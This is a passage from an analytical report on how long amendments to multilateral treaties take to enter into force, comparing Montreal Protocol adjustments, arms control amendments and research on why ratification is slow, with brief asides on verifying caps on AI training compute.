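Parties to the Montreal Protocol can also change some of its numbers without ratification. Under paragraph 9 of Article 2, they may "adjust" the limits on producing and consuming substances that the treaty already controls. They may also correct a substance's ozone-depleting potential, the weight it is given when governments add up different gases.

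Under the original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat reprints, the secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties try but fail to reach consensus, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounts for at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. The adjustment binds all parties six months after the depositary notifies them, unless the decision sets another date. Parties that voted against it can't opt out, which makes the procedure stronger than the one for the Health Regulations.

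The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, and at four of them they also adopted an amendment. Comparing the two routes at those four meetings holds the governments, the date and the state of the science constant.

| Meeting | Adjustments entered into force | Days from adoption | Days for the amendment from the same meeting |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| London, 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 251 | 773 |
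| Copenhagen, 1992 | 23 September 1993 | 302 | 566 |
| Vienna, 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 242 | No amendment |
| Montreal, 1997 | 4 June 1998 | 260 | 784 |
| Beijing, 1999 | 28 July 2000 | 238 | 815 |
| Montreal, 2007 | 14 May 2008 | 236 | No amendment |
| Quito, 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 224 | No amendment |

The adjustments took seven to ten months to enter into force, and the amendments took 1.9 to 3.4 times as long. When the 1990 adjustments entered into force, the London Amendment had two of the twenty ratifications it needed. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) approved that amendment nine months later.

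The fixed six months account for most of the time an adjustment takes, and the rest is paperwork. For the Quito adjustments, the depositary sent its notice on 21 December, 42 days after the meeting ended (United Nations, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2018). In 1997 the same step took 79 days. The 1995 adjustment to Annex E, which covers the pesticide methyl bromide, took longer because the parties chose 1 January 1997 as its effective date (United Nations, 1996).

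These ratios understate the advantage of adjustments, because an amendment binds only the states that have ratified it. The Copenhagen adjustments bound every party in September 1993, when the Copenhagen Amendment had fewer than half its ratifications. China did not join the amendment for almost another ten years.

In 2007, the parties used the adjustment procedure to bring forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of transitional refrigerants. HCFC production had been rising in developing countries, partly because of an unintended incentive in the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for funding emission cuts, according to IISD (2008). In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agreed that developing countries would freeze their HCFC production and consumption in 2013 at the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels. The change did not need ratification and was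 law within eight months, but its first new limit for those countries applied almost five years after that, which gave manufacturers time to prepare.

An adjustment can also loosen a limit. At Quito, the parties added an exemption for HCFC uses that they agree are essential, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*. Although the procedure is fast, the parties made no adjustments between 1999 and 2007, or between 2007 and 2018.

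### What an adjustment cannot do

The parties can add a substance to the treaty only by amendment, not by adjustment, even when it is chemically close to ones already listed. At the 1990 meeting they tightened the existing schedules by adjustment, but they needed the London Amendment to add ten more chlorofluorocarbons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The Beijing Amendment added bromochloromethane, which stayed outside the treaty's controls for the 815 days before the amendment entered into force. During such a wait, manufacturers are free to switch to the unlisted substance.

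Adjustments also can't create new kinds of obligation. The 1990 meeting created a financial mechanism to help developing countries comply, and the parties did this by amending the Protocol, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*. The power to adjust covers the amounts and timing of cuts, so the parties couldn't have used it to create a fund. They still avoided the full wait by setting up an interim fund, which began work in 1991, a year before the amendment entered into force.

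Adjustments take effect faster than amendments, but they are also limited to obligations that a state has already accepted through the slower process of ratification. HCFCs came under the Protocol through the Copenhagen Amendment, so a party that had not ratified that amendment had no HCFC schedule for the 2007 meeting to tighten. Myanmar, for example, joined the Copenhagen Amendment only in May 2009, a year after the adjustments had entered into force for "all parties".

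Hydrofluorocarbons do not deplete ozone and were not on any of the Montreal Protocol's lists, so the parties could not limit them by adjustment and had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment. Now that the gases are listed, the parties can tighten the limits by adjustment for the countries that have ratified Kigali.

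## Delays in arms control and nuclear security treaties

Some arms control amendments took far longer to enter into force than those to the Montreal Protocol, and some failed. Others entered into force within three years, and one technical change took about six months. One might expect longer delays in arms control because a rival that breaks a weapons limit threatens the governments that keep to it, a risk that phasing out a refrigerant does not carry.

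Most dates in the table come from depositaries or from *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2022), a list compiled by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The dates for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the flank agreement, the 1974 missile protocol, the 1990 verification protocol and the signing of the 1997 missile agreements are the commonly cited ones. For agreements that states signed rather than adopted, the delay is counted from signature.

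| Instrument | Kind | Adopted or signed | Consent needed | Entered into force | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Protocol IV on blinding lasers | Added protocol | 13 October 1995 | 20 states | 30 July 1998 | 2.8 |
| CCW, amended Protocol II on mines | Amendment | 3 May 1996 | 20 states | 3 December 1998 | 2.6 |
| CCW, Article 1 (extension to civil wars) | Amendment | 21 December 2001 | 20 states | 18 May 2004 | 2.4 |
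| CCW, Protocol V on explosive remnants | Added protocol | 28 November 2003 | 20 states | 12 November 2006 | 3.0 |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Amendment | 8 July 2005 | Two thirds of parties | 8 May 2016 | 10.8 |
| IAEA Statute, larger governing board | Amendment | 1 October 1999 | Two thirds of members | Still pending in 2025 | more than 25 |
| IAEA Statute, two-year budgets | Amendment | 1 October 1999 | Two thirds of members | Still pending in 2025 | more than 25 |
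| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Annex change | 27 November 2019 | None after adoption | 7 June 2020 | 0.5 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1974 protocol | Amending protocol | 3 July 1974 | Both parties | 24 May 1976 | 1.9 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | New treaty | 3 July 1974 | Both parties | 11 December 1990 | 16.4 |
| Threshold Test Ban, new verification protocol | Replacement protocol | 1 June 1990 | Both parties | 11 December 1990 | 0.5 |
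| ABM Treaty, 1997 agreements | Memorandum and agreed statements | 26 September 1997 | All five signatories | Never | – |
| START II, 1997 protocol | Amending protocol | 26 September 1997 | Both parties | Never | – |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, flank agreement | Amendment | 31 May 1996 | All 30 parties | 15 May 1997 | 1.0 |
| CFE Treaty, 1999 adaptation | Amending agreement | 19 November 1999 | All 30 signatories | Never | – |

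### Conventional weapons: twenty ratifications again

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Separate protocols cover each type of weapon, so the parties can update the treaty by amending the text or adding a protocol. Either way, the change takes effect six months after the twentieth state consents, a rule quoted in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of*.

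Choosing between an amendment and a protocol made little difference to the delay. The two amendments took 2.4 and 2.6 years to enter into force, and the two protocols took 2.8 and 3.0. States took between 697 and 896 days to supply twenty consents, counting back six months from each entry into force. The five Montreal Protocol amendments took between 398 and 725 days to reach the same number. Weapons treaties were slower, but a threshold of twenty led to delays of roughly two or three years in both fields.

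By late September 1996, almost a year after the parties adopted the ban on blinding lasers, only Finland had signed up to it, and no state had signed up to the new rules on mines.

*CCW Amended Protocol II*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, attributes the protocol's new rules to the growing worldwide problem of landmines. The rules restricted mines without banning them, and governments that wanted a ban negotiated the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention instead. That treaty opened for signature in December 1997, nineteen months after the parties had adopted the amended protocol. It needed forty ratifications, twice as many as the protocol, yet it entered into force only three months after the protocol did. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined the amended protocol but, as of January 2022, had not joined the ban. Negotiating a new treaty among willing states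 was quicker, but it left out several of the largest military powers.

The original convention covered wars between states, and the 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars. Canada consented first, seven months after adoption. Norway's consent on 18 November 2003 was the twentieth, going by the dates in *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. China, France and the United Kingdom were among the first twenty, but India joined in 2005, Russia in 2007 and the United States in 2009.

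The amendment covers civil wars, so acceptance matters most in the countries fighting one. Among these, Sri Lanka accepted it in 2004, Colombia in 2009, Afghanistan in 2017 and the Philippines in 2022. The United Nations' depositary page, *Amendement à l'article premier de la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation*, lists 90 parties, but not Pakistan, which belongs to the original convention. The 2.4-year delay is therefore a poor guide to when the amendment reached the wars it was meant to regulate.

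SIPRI dates this amendment to 21 November 2001, a month too early. The review conference that adopted it ran from 11 to 21 December. Using SIPRI's date would lengthen the delay from 879 days to 909.

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers some of the same weapons but sets no ratification threshold for amendments to its article on war crimes. Each amendment binds a party one year after that party accepts it. In December 2017 the parties adopted an amendment that makes the use of blinding lasers a war crime. Four years later, nine of the 123 parties had accepted it, compared with 109 parties to Protocol IV. Having no threshold lets willing states adopt an amendment without waiting for others, but it gives the others no reason to accept it.

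### Physical protection: unanimous adoption, then almost eleven years

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally required states to guard civilian nuclear material during international transport. An amendment extended this duty to nuclear facilities, such as power plants, and to material in domestic use and storage. It also created new criminal offences and arrangements for recovering stolen material. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2016) reports that states adopted the amendment unanimously. The head of the IAEA, the treaty's depositary, called it "the single most important step" the world could take to strengthen nuclear security.

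The amendment still took 3,957 days to enter into force, and the waiting period accounted for only thirty of them. Nicaragua deposited the decisive ratification, the 102nd, on 8 April 2016, according to the IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May*.

The amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material was delayed partly because it needed ratification by two thirds of the parties. The Convention had about 110 parties when the amendment was adopted, so a threshold fixed then would have been about 75 ratifications. IAEA (2016) gives the total as 152 parties, so the depositary was counting current members. New members had therefore raised the requirement by more than a third, to 102. New members also raised the requirement for years under the Basel Convention.

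National legislation was another obstacle. The US Senate approved the amendment in September 2008, but Congress did not pass the necessary criminal provisions until June 2015. The United States ratified the amendment that July, almost seven years after the Senate's approval.

Ratification sped up near the end. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2015) lists 88 ratifications on 15 September 2015, an average of fewer than nine a year. Fourteen more followed in under seven months, about three times the earlier rate. World leaders had held nuclear security summits since 2010, and the last one ended in Washington on 1 April 2016. Cameroon deposited its ratification that day, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2024). The summit probably helped, although governments may also have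 hurried because the threshold was close.

If the threshold had been twenty ratifications, the amendment would have entered into force years earlier, but for only twenty states. That would still have had some value, because a government can guard its own reactors whatever its neighbours do, and many presumably improved their security before ratifying. Cooperation over stolen material depends more on which other states have joined. In January 2022 the original convention had 164 parties and the amended one had 127. South Africa, Belarus and Brazil were among those that had not joined the amended convention. Brazil ratified the amendment that March, almost seventeen years after its adoption.

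Two amendments to the IAEA's own statute have fared worse. In October 1999 the members adopted one to enlarge the agency's governing board from 35 to 43 seats and another to allow two-year budgets. Each needs acceptance by two thirds of all members and would then bind every member. Neither had entered into force by 2025. Three earlier amendments to the statute, adopted in 1961, 1970 and 1984, took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989. Membership has grown from about 130 to about 180 since 1999, which has raised the number of acceptances needed. The agency also already plans its work in two-year cycles, so members lose little by ignoring the budget amendment.

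### The Chemical Weapons Convention's technical route

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, including sarin and VX. Under Article XV, the parties can change the schedules without ratification if the change is administrative or technical. The parties did not change the schedules between April 1997, when the Convention entered into force, and June 2020. They did use the same article in 1999 to ease shipments of a toxin for medical testing.

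On 4 March 2018 an attacker poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a novichok nerve agent. The agent was not covered by the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which list the chemicals subject to special controls. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the response at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. Within a month of the attack, Guatemala suggested changing the schedules. Later in April, Russia asked the OPCW's director-general to prepare a draft, but only a party to the treaty can start the procedure, and none did so until October.

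| Step | Date | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---:|
| Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose the change | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| The Executive Council, a body of elected members, backs it | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| The conference of all parties adopts it | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| The director-general notifies the parties | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
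| The change enters into force | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

After the Council makes a recommendation, the parties have ninety days to object. Without an objection, the change would have passed in mid-April 2019 and entered into force around 11 October, a little under a year after the proposal. Russia's objection sent the matter to the annual conference and added about eight months. Russia had made its own proposals in November 2018, but the Council had rejected them because one of the five chemical groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. After Russia revised its proposals, the conference adopted both sets by consensus.

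Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an objection therefore forces a full debate, and the result binds every party, including the objector. This lets one government delay a change for all parties until the next conference. Under the International Health Regulations, by contrast, a state that objects in time exempts itself from the change.

Sources disagree about when the change took effect. Kelle gives 20 June 2020, but OPCW (2019) gives 7 June, which is exactly 180 days after the notice. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 for Canada, even though Canada had co-sponsored the change. Since the Convention sets a single date for all parties, Canada's later date may reflect Canadian law.

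The novichok amendment entered into force 193 days after its adoption, but 826 days after the attack. The longer interval slightly exceeds the time the Kigali Amendment took from adoption to entry into force. Speculation about novichoks had circulated long before the attack. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011 but found no verifiable information. Published accounts gave inconsistent chemical structures, and there was no reliable data on toxicity. A fast amendment procedure couldn't help while nobody could confidently specify which chemicals to add.

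The new list also went out of date quickly. In August 2020, about ten weeks after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW tests found a related nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule.

The parties could tolerate these gaps because the Convention's main prohibition does not depend on the schedules. It forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the Salisbury attack in 2018 was illegal even though the schedules did not yet list the nerve agent used. The schedules matter for declarations, inspections and laboratory databases, so the delay in updating them weakened monitoring.

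European states have an even faster procedure for the Vienna Document, a set of rules on exchanging military information. Because the rules are politically rather than legally binding, they need no ratification. States adopted the current version on 30 November 2011, and it took effect the next day. The document provides for an update every five years, but according to SIPRI, states agreed on none in 2016 or 2021. Disagreement among governments has kept the text unchanged for more than a decade.

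### The Threshold Test Ban: a limit that was hard to measure

On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow. One was a protocol to the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The protocol cut the number of permitted defence sites from two to one for each side and entered into force in under two years. The other agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, took more than sixteen years to enter into force. It forbids underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons (about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb).

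Satellites could detect a missile defence site but could not measure an underground explosion, so each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves. These estimates were uncertain partly because the same bomb produces a stronger signal in hard rock than in soft. In the 1980s American officials put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, so an explosion at the 150-kiloton limit might register as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. A government that complied could therefore be accused of cheating, and one that exceeded the limit could plausibly deny it. A cap on training compute would be similarly hard to verify if other states had to estimate a developer's compute use from outside.

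As a partial remedy, the original verification protocol required the two governments to exchange geological data and the true yields of some past tests, which would let each calibrate its seismic estimates. But they would do this only when they exchanged ratifications, so the United States would have to accept the limit before it had the data to show whether it could check compliance.

The US government sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976 with a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Senate approved neither. From 1977 President Carter sought a ban on all nuclear tests instead. President Reagan's administration said the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, though many seismologists thought the administration's estimates of Soviet test yields were too high. The administration refused to ratify the treaty without better verification.

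In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear test on its territory. Their teams placed instruments near the explosions and compared the results with seismic readings. On 1 June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol that gave each the right to take measurements at the other's larger tests. The Senate approved the treaties that September, and they entered into force on 11 December, 193 days after the protocol was signed.

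About 97 per cent of the treaty's delay thus came before the two sides agreed on verification, but verification did not cause all of it. Carter's hopes for a wider ban also contributed, and much better relations between the two countries by 1990 made both the new protocol and its ratification easier. Some American officials may have used verification as a reason not to be bound. Still, the 1988 experiment showed that the two sides had a real technical dispute to resolve, and ratification followed quickly once they had resolved it.

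As with the Basel Ban, governments acted before the law required them to. The limit was supposed to apply from 31 March 1976, and both countries said they would observe it, but for fourteen years neither could prove that the other was doing so. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, 48 days before the treaty entered into force, so the limit never legally bound any Soviet test.

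### Whether fewer parties make a treaty faster

Bilateral treaties need approval from fewer parliaments and don't require a long campaign to collect ratifications. SIPRI lists eight arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. All eight are new treaties rather than amendments, but their delays give a wider sample.

| Treaty | Signed | Entered into force | Delay in years |
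|---|---|---|---:|
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 0.4 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | 16.4 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 28 May 1976 | 11 December 1990 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 0.5 |
| START I, strategic nuclear weapons | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 3.3 |
| START II | 3 January 1993 | Never | – |
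| Moscow Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 1.0 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 0.8 |

Four of the eight treaties entered into force in about a year or less, faster than any of the multilateral ratifications in the first table except the CFE flank agreement. Two took more than fourteen years and one failed. The list leaves out the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force. START I was slow partly because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had to take on its obligations.

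A two-party treaty has the weakness that either party can block it. If Canada had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in March 1994, another country would soon have supplied the twentieth ratification, but no other country can take the place of the United States or Russia in a treaty between them. Their treaties progress quickly when both governments want them, but stop if either government loses interest or objects.

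START II also shows how delay can create the need for an amendment, which can then be delayed itself. The treaty gave the two countries until 1 January 2003 to make deep cuts in their nuclear forces. By September 1997 almost half of that time had passed and the treaty was still not in force, so they signed a protocol extending the deadline to the end of 2007. The US Senate had already approved the original treaty, but the protocol needed separate approval.

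On the same day, the United States and Russia signed the 1997 ABM agreements with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. These would have admitted the three smaller states to the ABM Treaty and distinguished forbidden strategic defences from permitted defences against shorter-range missiles. Russia ratified them in April 2000 and made START II conditional on American ratification of both the agreements and the protocol. The United States ratified neither and withdrew from the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. Russia abandoned START II the next day. Because there were only two main parties, each could withhold ratification of one agreement to gain leverage over another.

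Requiring every party's consent is even riskier in a larger group. If each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of ratifying within a given period, the chance that two governments both ratify is 81 per cent, but the chance that thirty all ratify is about 4 per cent. By contrast, a treaty open to 150 states that needs twenty ratifications would enter into force even if only one government in five ratified.

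Governments' decisions to approve a treaty change depend on what other governments do, which can speed up or delay its entry into force. Both happened with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limits tanks, artillery and aircraft across Europe. All thirty parties approved the 1996 flank agreement, which relaxed the limits on Russia and Ukraine in certain areas, within a year. In 1999 they signed a much larger revision that would have replaced the balance between two military blocs with limits for each country. Many signatories refused to ratify it until Russia carried out related commitments concerning Georgia and Moldova. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia deposited ratifications. Ukraine's parliament approved the revision, but Ukraine never deposited its ratification. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023, when the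 revision had still not entered into force.

Two nuclear weapons treaties are at opposite extremes in whose ratification they require. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time. By January 2022 it had 170 ratifications, but eight of the 44 states were missing, including the United States, China and India, and Russia has since revoked its ratification. After thirty years the treaty is still not in force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, needed ratification by any fifty states and entered into force three and a half years later, with no nuclear-armed state among its parties.

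## Summarising the delays and explaining their spread

It helps to average only the 26 delays for amendments that needed ratification by more than two parties, including the three older amendments to the IAEA's statute. The other entries aren't comparable. Annex changes and the Health Regulations needed no ratifications, added protocols and new treaties didn't replace an existing text, and the American-Russian agreements depended on two governments.

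Of the 26 amendments, 21 have entered into force, after an average of 7.9 years. This average excludes the other five, of which four have already waited longer than 7.9 years and one failed. It therefore understates how long amendments take, and the error grows as more amendments get stuck.

### Counting the amendments that are still waiting

Medical researchers had a similar problem, because some patients are still alive when a study ends and their survival times are unknown. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard remedy in 1958. The Kaplan-Meier method uses what is known about each case, including the minimum time that an unfinished case has lasted.

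A small example uses the latest amendment to each treaty, if states adopted it in 1999 or later and it needed ratifications from more than two parties. This gives ten amendments, chosen without regard to how long they took. Seven are in force. The other three are the London Protocol's geoengineering amendment, which had been pending for a little over eleven years at the last count; the IAEA's, which has been pending for more than 25 years (its two amendments date from the same day, so the example uses one); and the 1999 revision of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which failed.

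We estimate the share of amendments still waiting after a given delay by looking at each delay, up to that one, at which an amendment entered into force. For each, we count the amendments still waiting just before that point and calculate the share that remained waiting after it. We then multiply these shares together.

| Delay in years | Entered into force | Waiting just before | Share remaining | Running product |
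|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.2 | Kigali; Trade Facilitation Agreement | 10 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 2.4 | Conventional weapons, civil wars | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 8.1 | Doha | 7 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 10.8 | Physical protection of nuclear material | 6 | 5/6 | 0.50 |
| 13 | Espoo, second amendment | 4 | 3/4 | 0.38 |
| 20 | Aarhus | 3 | 2/3 | 0.25 |

The number of amendments still waiting falls from six to four between the fourth and fifth rows because one entered into force and the geoengineering amendment is no longer counted. Nobody knows what will happen to that amendment after its eleventh year. The IAEA amendment and the failed European one are counted throughout.

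The median delay is 10.8 years, the point at which the running product first falls to one half. The seven amendments in force have a median of 8.1 years and a mean of 8.4. Adding the other three at their shortest possible waits (11, 24 and 25 years) would raise the mean to 11.9, which is still too low. There is no true mean, because one of the ten will never enter into force, but the median doesn't depend on how long the slowest cases take.

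The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only ten cases. Its standard error at 10.8 years is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 16 percentage points. If these amendments were a random sample, the true share still waiting after eleven years could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. The method also assumes that a pending amendment has the same prospects as others that have waited as long. That is doubtful for the geoengineering amendment, which few states have ratified.

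Published averages often have the same flaw. *The Post-Agreement Negotiation Process* (Spector and Korula, 1992) reported that countries took 5.8 years on average to ratify 33 global environmental treaties, but it sampled only treaties already in force. A companion study, *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992), left out the Law of the Sea Convention because it had not entered into force ten years after its adoption. The convention entered into force in 1994, after almost twelve years.

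The flaw can also create a false trend. In *Post-Negotiation*, Spector (1992) found that ratification times had fallen decade by decade, to about three years in the 1980s, and suggested better communication between countries as one reason. But his data came from a register published in 1991, so it could include a sixty-year delay for a treaty from the 1920s but no delay longer than eleven years for a treaty from 1980. Recent treaties would therefore have had shorter recorded times even if governments had become no faster.

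### Medians by family, and the cases people remember

The same method gives a median delay of 8 years for all 26 amendments. The median for the 21 in force is 3 years, so leaving out the five that are not in force cuts the median by more than half.

| Family | Amendments | In force | Median delay in years | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 5 | 5 | 2.1 | 1.5 (Copenhagen) | 2.2 (Beijing) |
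| Other environmental treaties | 9 | 7 | 20 | 8 (CITES, Bonn) | 30 (CITES, Gaborone) |
| World Trade Organization | 2 | 2 | Too few | 2.2 (Trade Facilitation) | 11 (TRIPS) |
| Conventional weapons | 2 | 2 | Too few | 2.4 (civil wars) | 2.6 (mines) |
| Nuclear security and the IAEA | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 (1961 amendment) | More than 25 (1999 amendments) |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 2 | 1 | Too few | 1.0 (flank agreement) | Never (1999 revision) |
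| All | 26 | 21 | 8 | 1.0 | Never |

The overall median of 8 years is sensitive to small changes in the list of amendments, because few of them took about that long. Twelve entered into force within five years, and the other fourteen took at least eight or are still not in force. The median falls at the edge of the gap between these groups. Without the three early IAEA amendments, for instance, it would be 10.8 years. A more informative summary is that an amendment tends to take either two or three years or well over eight. The median of 20 years for the other environmental treaties is also sensitive to small changes, since 48 per cent of their amendments had entered into force by year 13.

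A selective list of well-known cases can make treaties seem slow or fast. The Basel Ban, Gaborone, TRIPS, Doha and the nuclear material amendment have a median delay of 11 years and a mean of 16.8, while Kigali, Copenhagen and the Trade Facilitation Agreement have a median of 2.2 years. The median for all eight cases lies between the two.

Looking at all the amendments to each treaty corrects some of this. The three earlier amendments to the IAEA's statute took about two, three and five years, so the two still pending don't show that the statute is almost impossible to amend. The Gaborone amendment to CITES took thirty years, but that looks less typical given that the Bonn amendment took eight. Kigali, the famous Montreal Protocol case, is representative, since its total delay is close to the median for the protocol's amendments.

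The 26 amendments are not a random sample either. Several of the treaties attract attention because an amendment stalled, and a treaty that states amended without trouble is easy to overlook. In *Checking for Updates*, Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) similarly complain that much of the research on how treaties change concentrates on a few prominent agreements, such as those on climate and endangered species. Including every amendment in a depositary's register, even the obscure ones, would avoid this problem. Until someone does this, the medians describe these 26 amendments and are only a rough guide to others.

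### Why a country's delay is not a treaty's delay

Most statistical research measures how long individual countries take to ratify a treaty, but an amendment's delay depends on when the number of ratifications reaches the threshold.

Suppose ten countries ratify an amendment after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 30 years, an average of 7.3 years. If the amendment needs two ratifications, it reaches its threshold after one year. If it needs two thirds of the countries, it reaches its threshold after six years, when the seventh country ratifies. A three-quarters rule requires an eighth country, which takes nine years, and a unanimity rule takes thirty. The ratification times are the same in each case, so the average alone can't show when an amendment will enter into force.

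Real ratification dates follow a similar pattern. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024) analyses 4,467 ratification dates for 51 environmental treaties, excluding amendments, and finds many fairly quick ratifications followed by a long tail of slow ones. The median delay was 328 days for the Paris Agreement on climate change but 4,812 days, or about 13 years, for a convention on shared rivers. Because of the long tail, average delays exceed medians, and each further ratification usually takes longer to obtain than the last.

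This also affects how to read research on the causes of delay. Something that delays only the slowest third of countries, such as a lack of trained officials, hardly matters to an amendment that needs twenty ratifications, but it could add years to the wait for one that needs ratification by three quarters of the parties.

### What research has found about slow ratification

Wealthier countries tend to ratify faster. Developed countries took an average of 359 days to ratify the Trade Facilitation Agreement, while developing countries took 832. Larouche-Maltais and Abdellatif found that the level of development accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratification time between members. Politically stable countries also ratified faster, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). It made no significant difference whether a country's constitution lets treaties apply directly or requires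 a domestic law first. These patterns come from a single, popular trade agreement.

Spector and Korula looked for similar patterns in 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972. For each of 30 European countries and the European Community, they calculated the average time from a treaty's adoption until it took effect for that party, then correlated these averages with national characteristics. The overall average was 4.2 years, and the parties' averages ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 years.

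Richer countries were somewhat faster, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and was based on at most 31 parties. The Nordic countries averaged 3.5 years, compared with 4.3 for the rest. Communist eastern Europe was no faster than the west, although its parliaments approved whatever their governments sent them. Spector and Korula suggest that rival ministries caused delays there much as lobbying and debate did in democracies.

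They also found that countries ratified sooner where more people worried about climate change (−0.49), but much later where more people worried about local waste disposal (0.77). The second result needs caution because the opinion data covered only fourteen countries and the Community, and Korula reports the same coefficient as a result about drinking water.

The subject of a treaty mattered as well. The European parties took an average of 2.5 years over treaties on the atmosphere and 5.2 over those on sea and river pollution. In the global sample of 33, treaties on a single issue took 4.75 years and those combining several took 7.2. The slowest category, at 10.1 years, combined conservation with restrictions on industry, but it contained only four treaties. That delay still fits the idea that businesses resist rules that cost them money, as a cap on AI training would.

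Researchers disagree about whether the design of a treaty matters. Onderco and Vignoli (2024), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied how long states took to join disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join treaties with stronger legal obligations, and faster to join treaties that had precise rules or delegated more authority to outside bodies, for example to settle disputes. States with rivals were slower to join, and there was only weak evidence that states with allies were faster.

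By contrast, *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of treaty design on ratification in a database of 128 arms control agreements. It compared each agreement's ratification gap, the share of signatories that had not ratified, with its number of verification mechanisms, its provisions on compliance and disputes, and whether it was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a study of more than 200 global environmental treaties, likewise found no significant effect of specific obligations, monitoring or enforcement on the number of ratifications.

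These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different outcomes. Onderco and Vignoli would count a state that ratifies after fifteen years as slow, but that state no longer adds to the gap that Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured. Demanding obligations could therefore delay ratification without preventing it. The null result on arms control is also the weaker evidence, because it came from a two-day research event and measured how intrusive verification was by simply counting mechanisms.

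Other work links delays to domestic politics. In *Delayed ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2013) studied how long pairs of countries took to ratify investment treaties after signing them. In an earlier draft (2011), they reported that greater legal hurdles delayed ratification, while political constraints on leaders did so only under some conditions. Ratification was faster where the political system was open and predictable, and where governments were better able to foresee obstacles.

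A government's enthusiasm during negotiations is a poor guide to how soon it will ratify a treaty. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, examined 52 multilateral treaties from 1990 to 2005 and found that countries with more diplomats at the talks were more likely to sign, but no more likely to ratify promptly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to a convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131 in three months, but many of them took a long time to ratify it.

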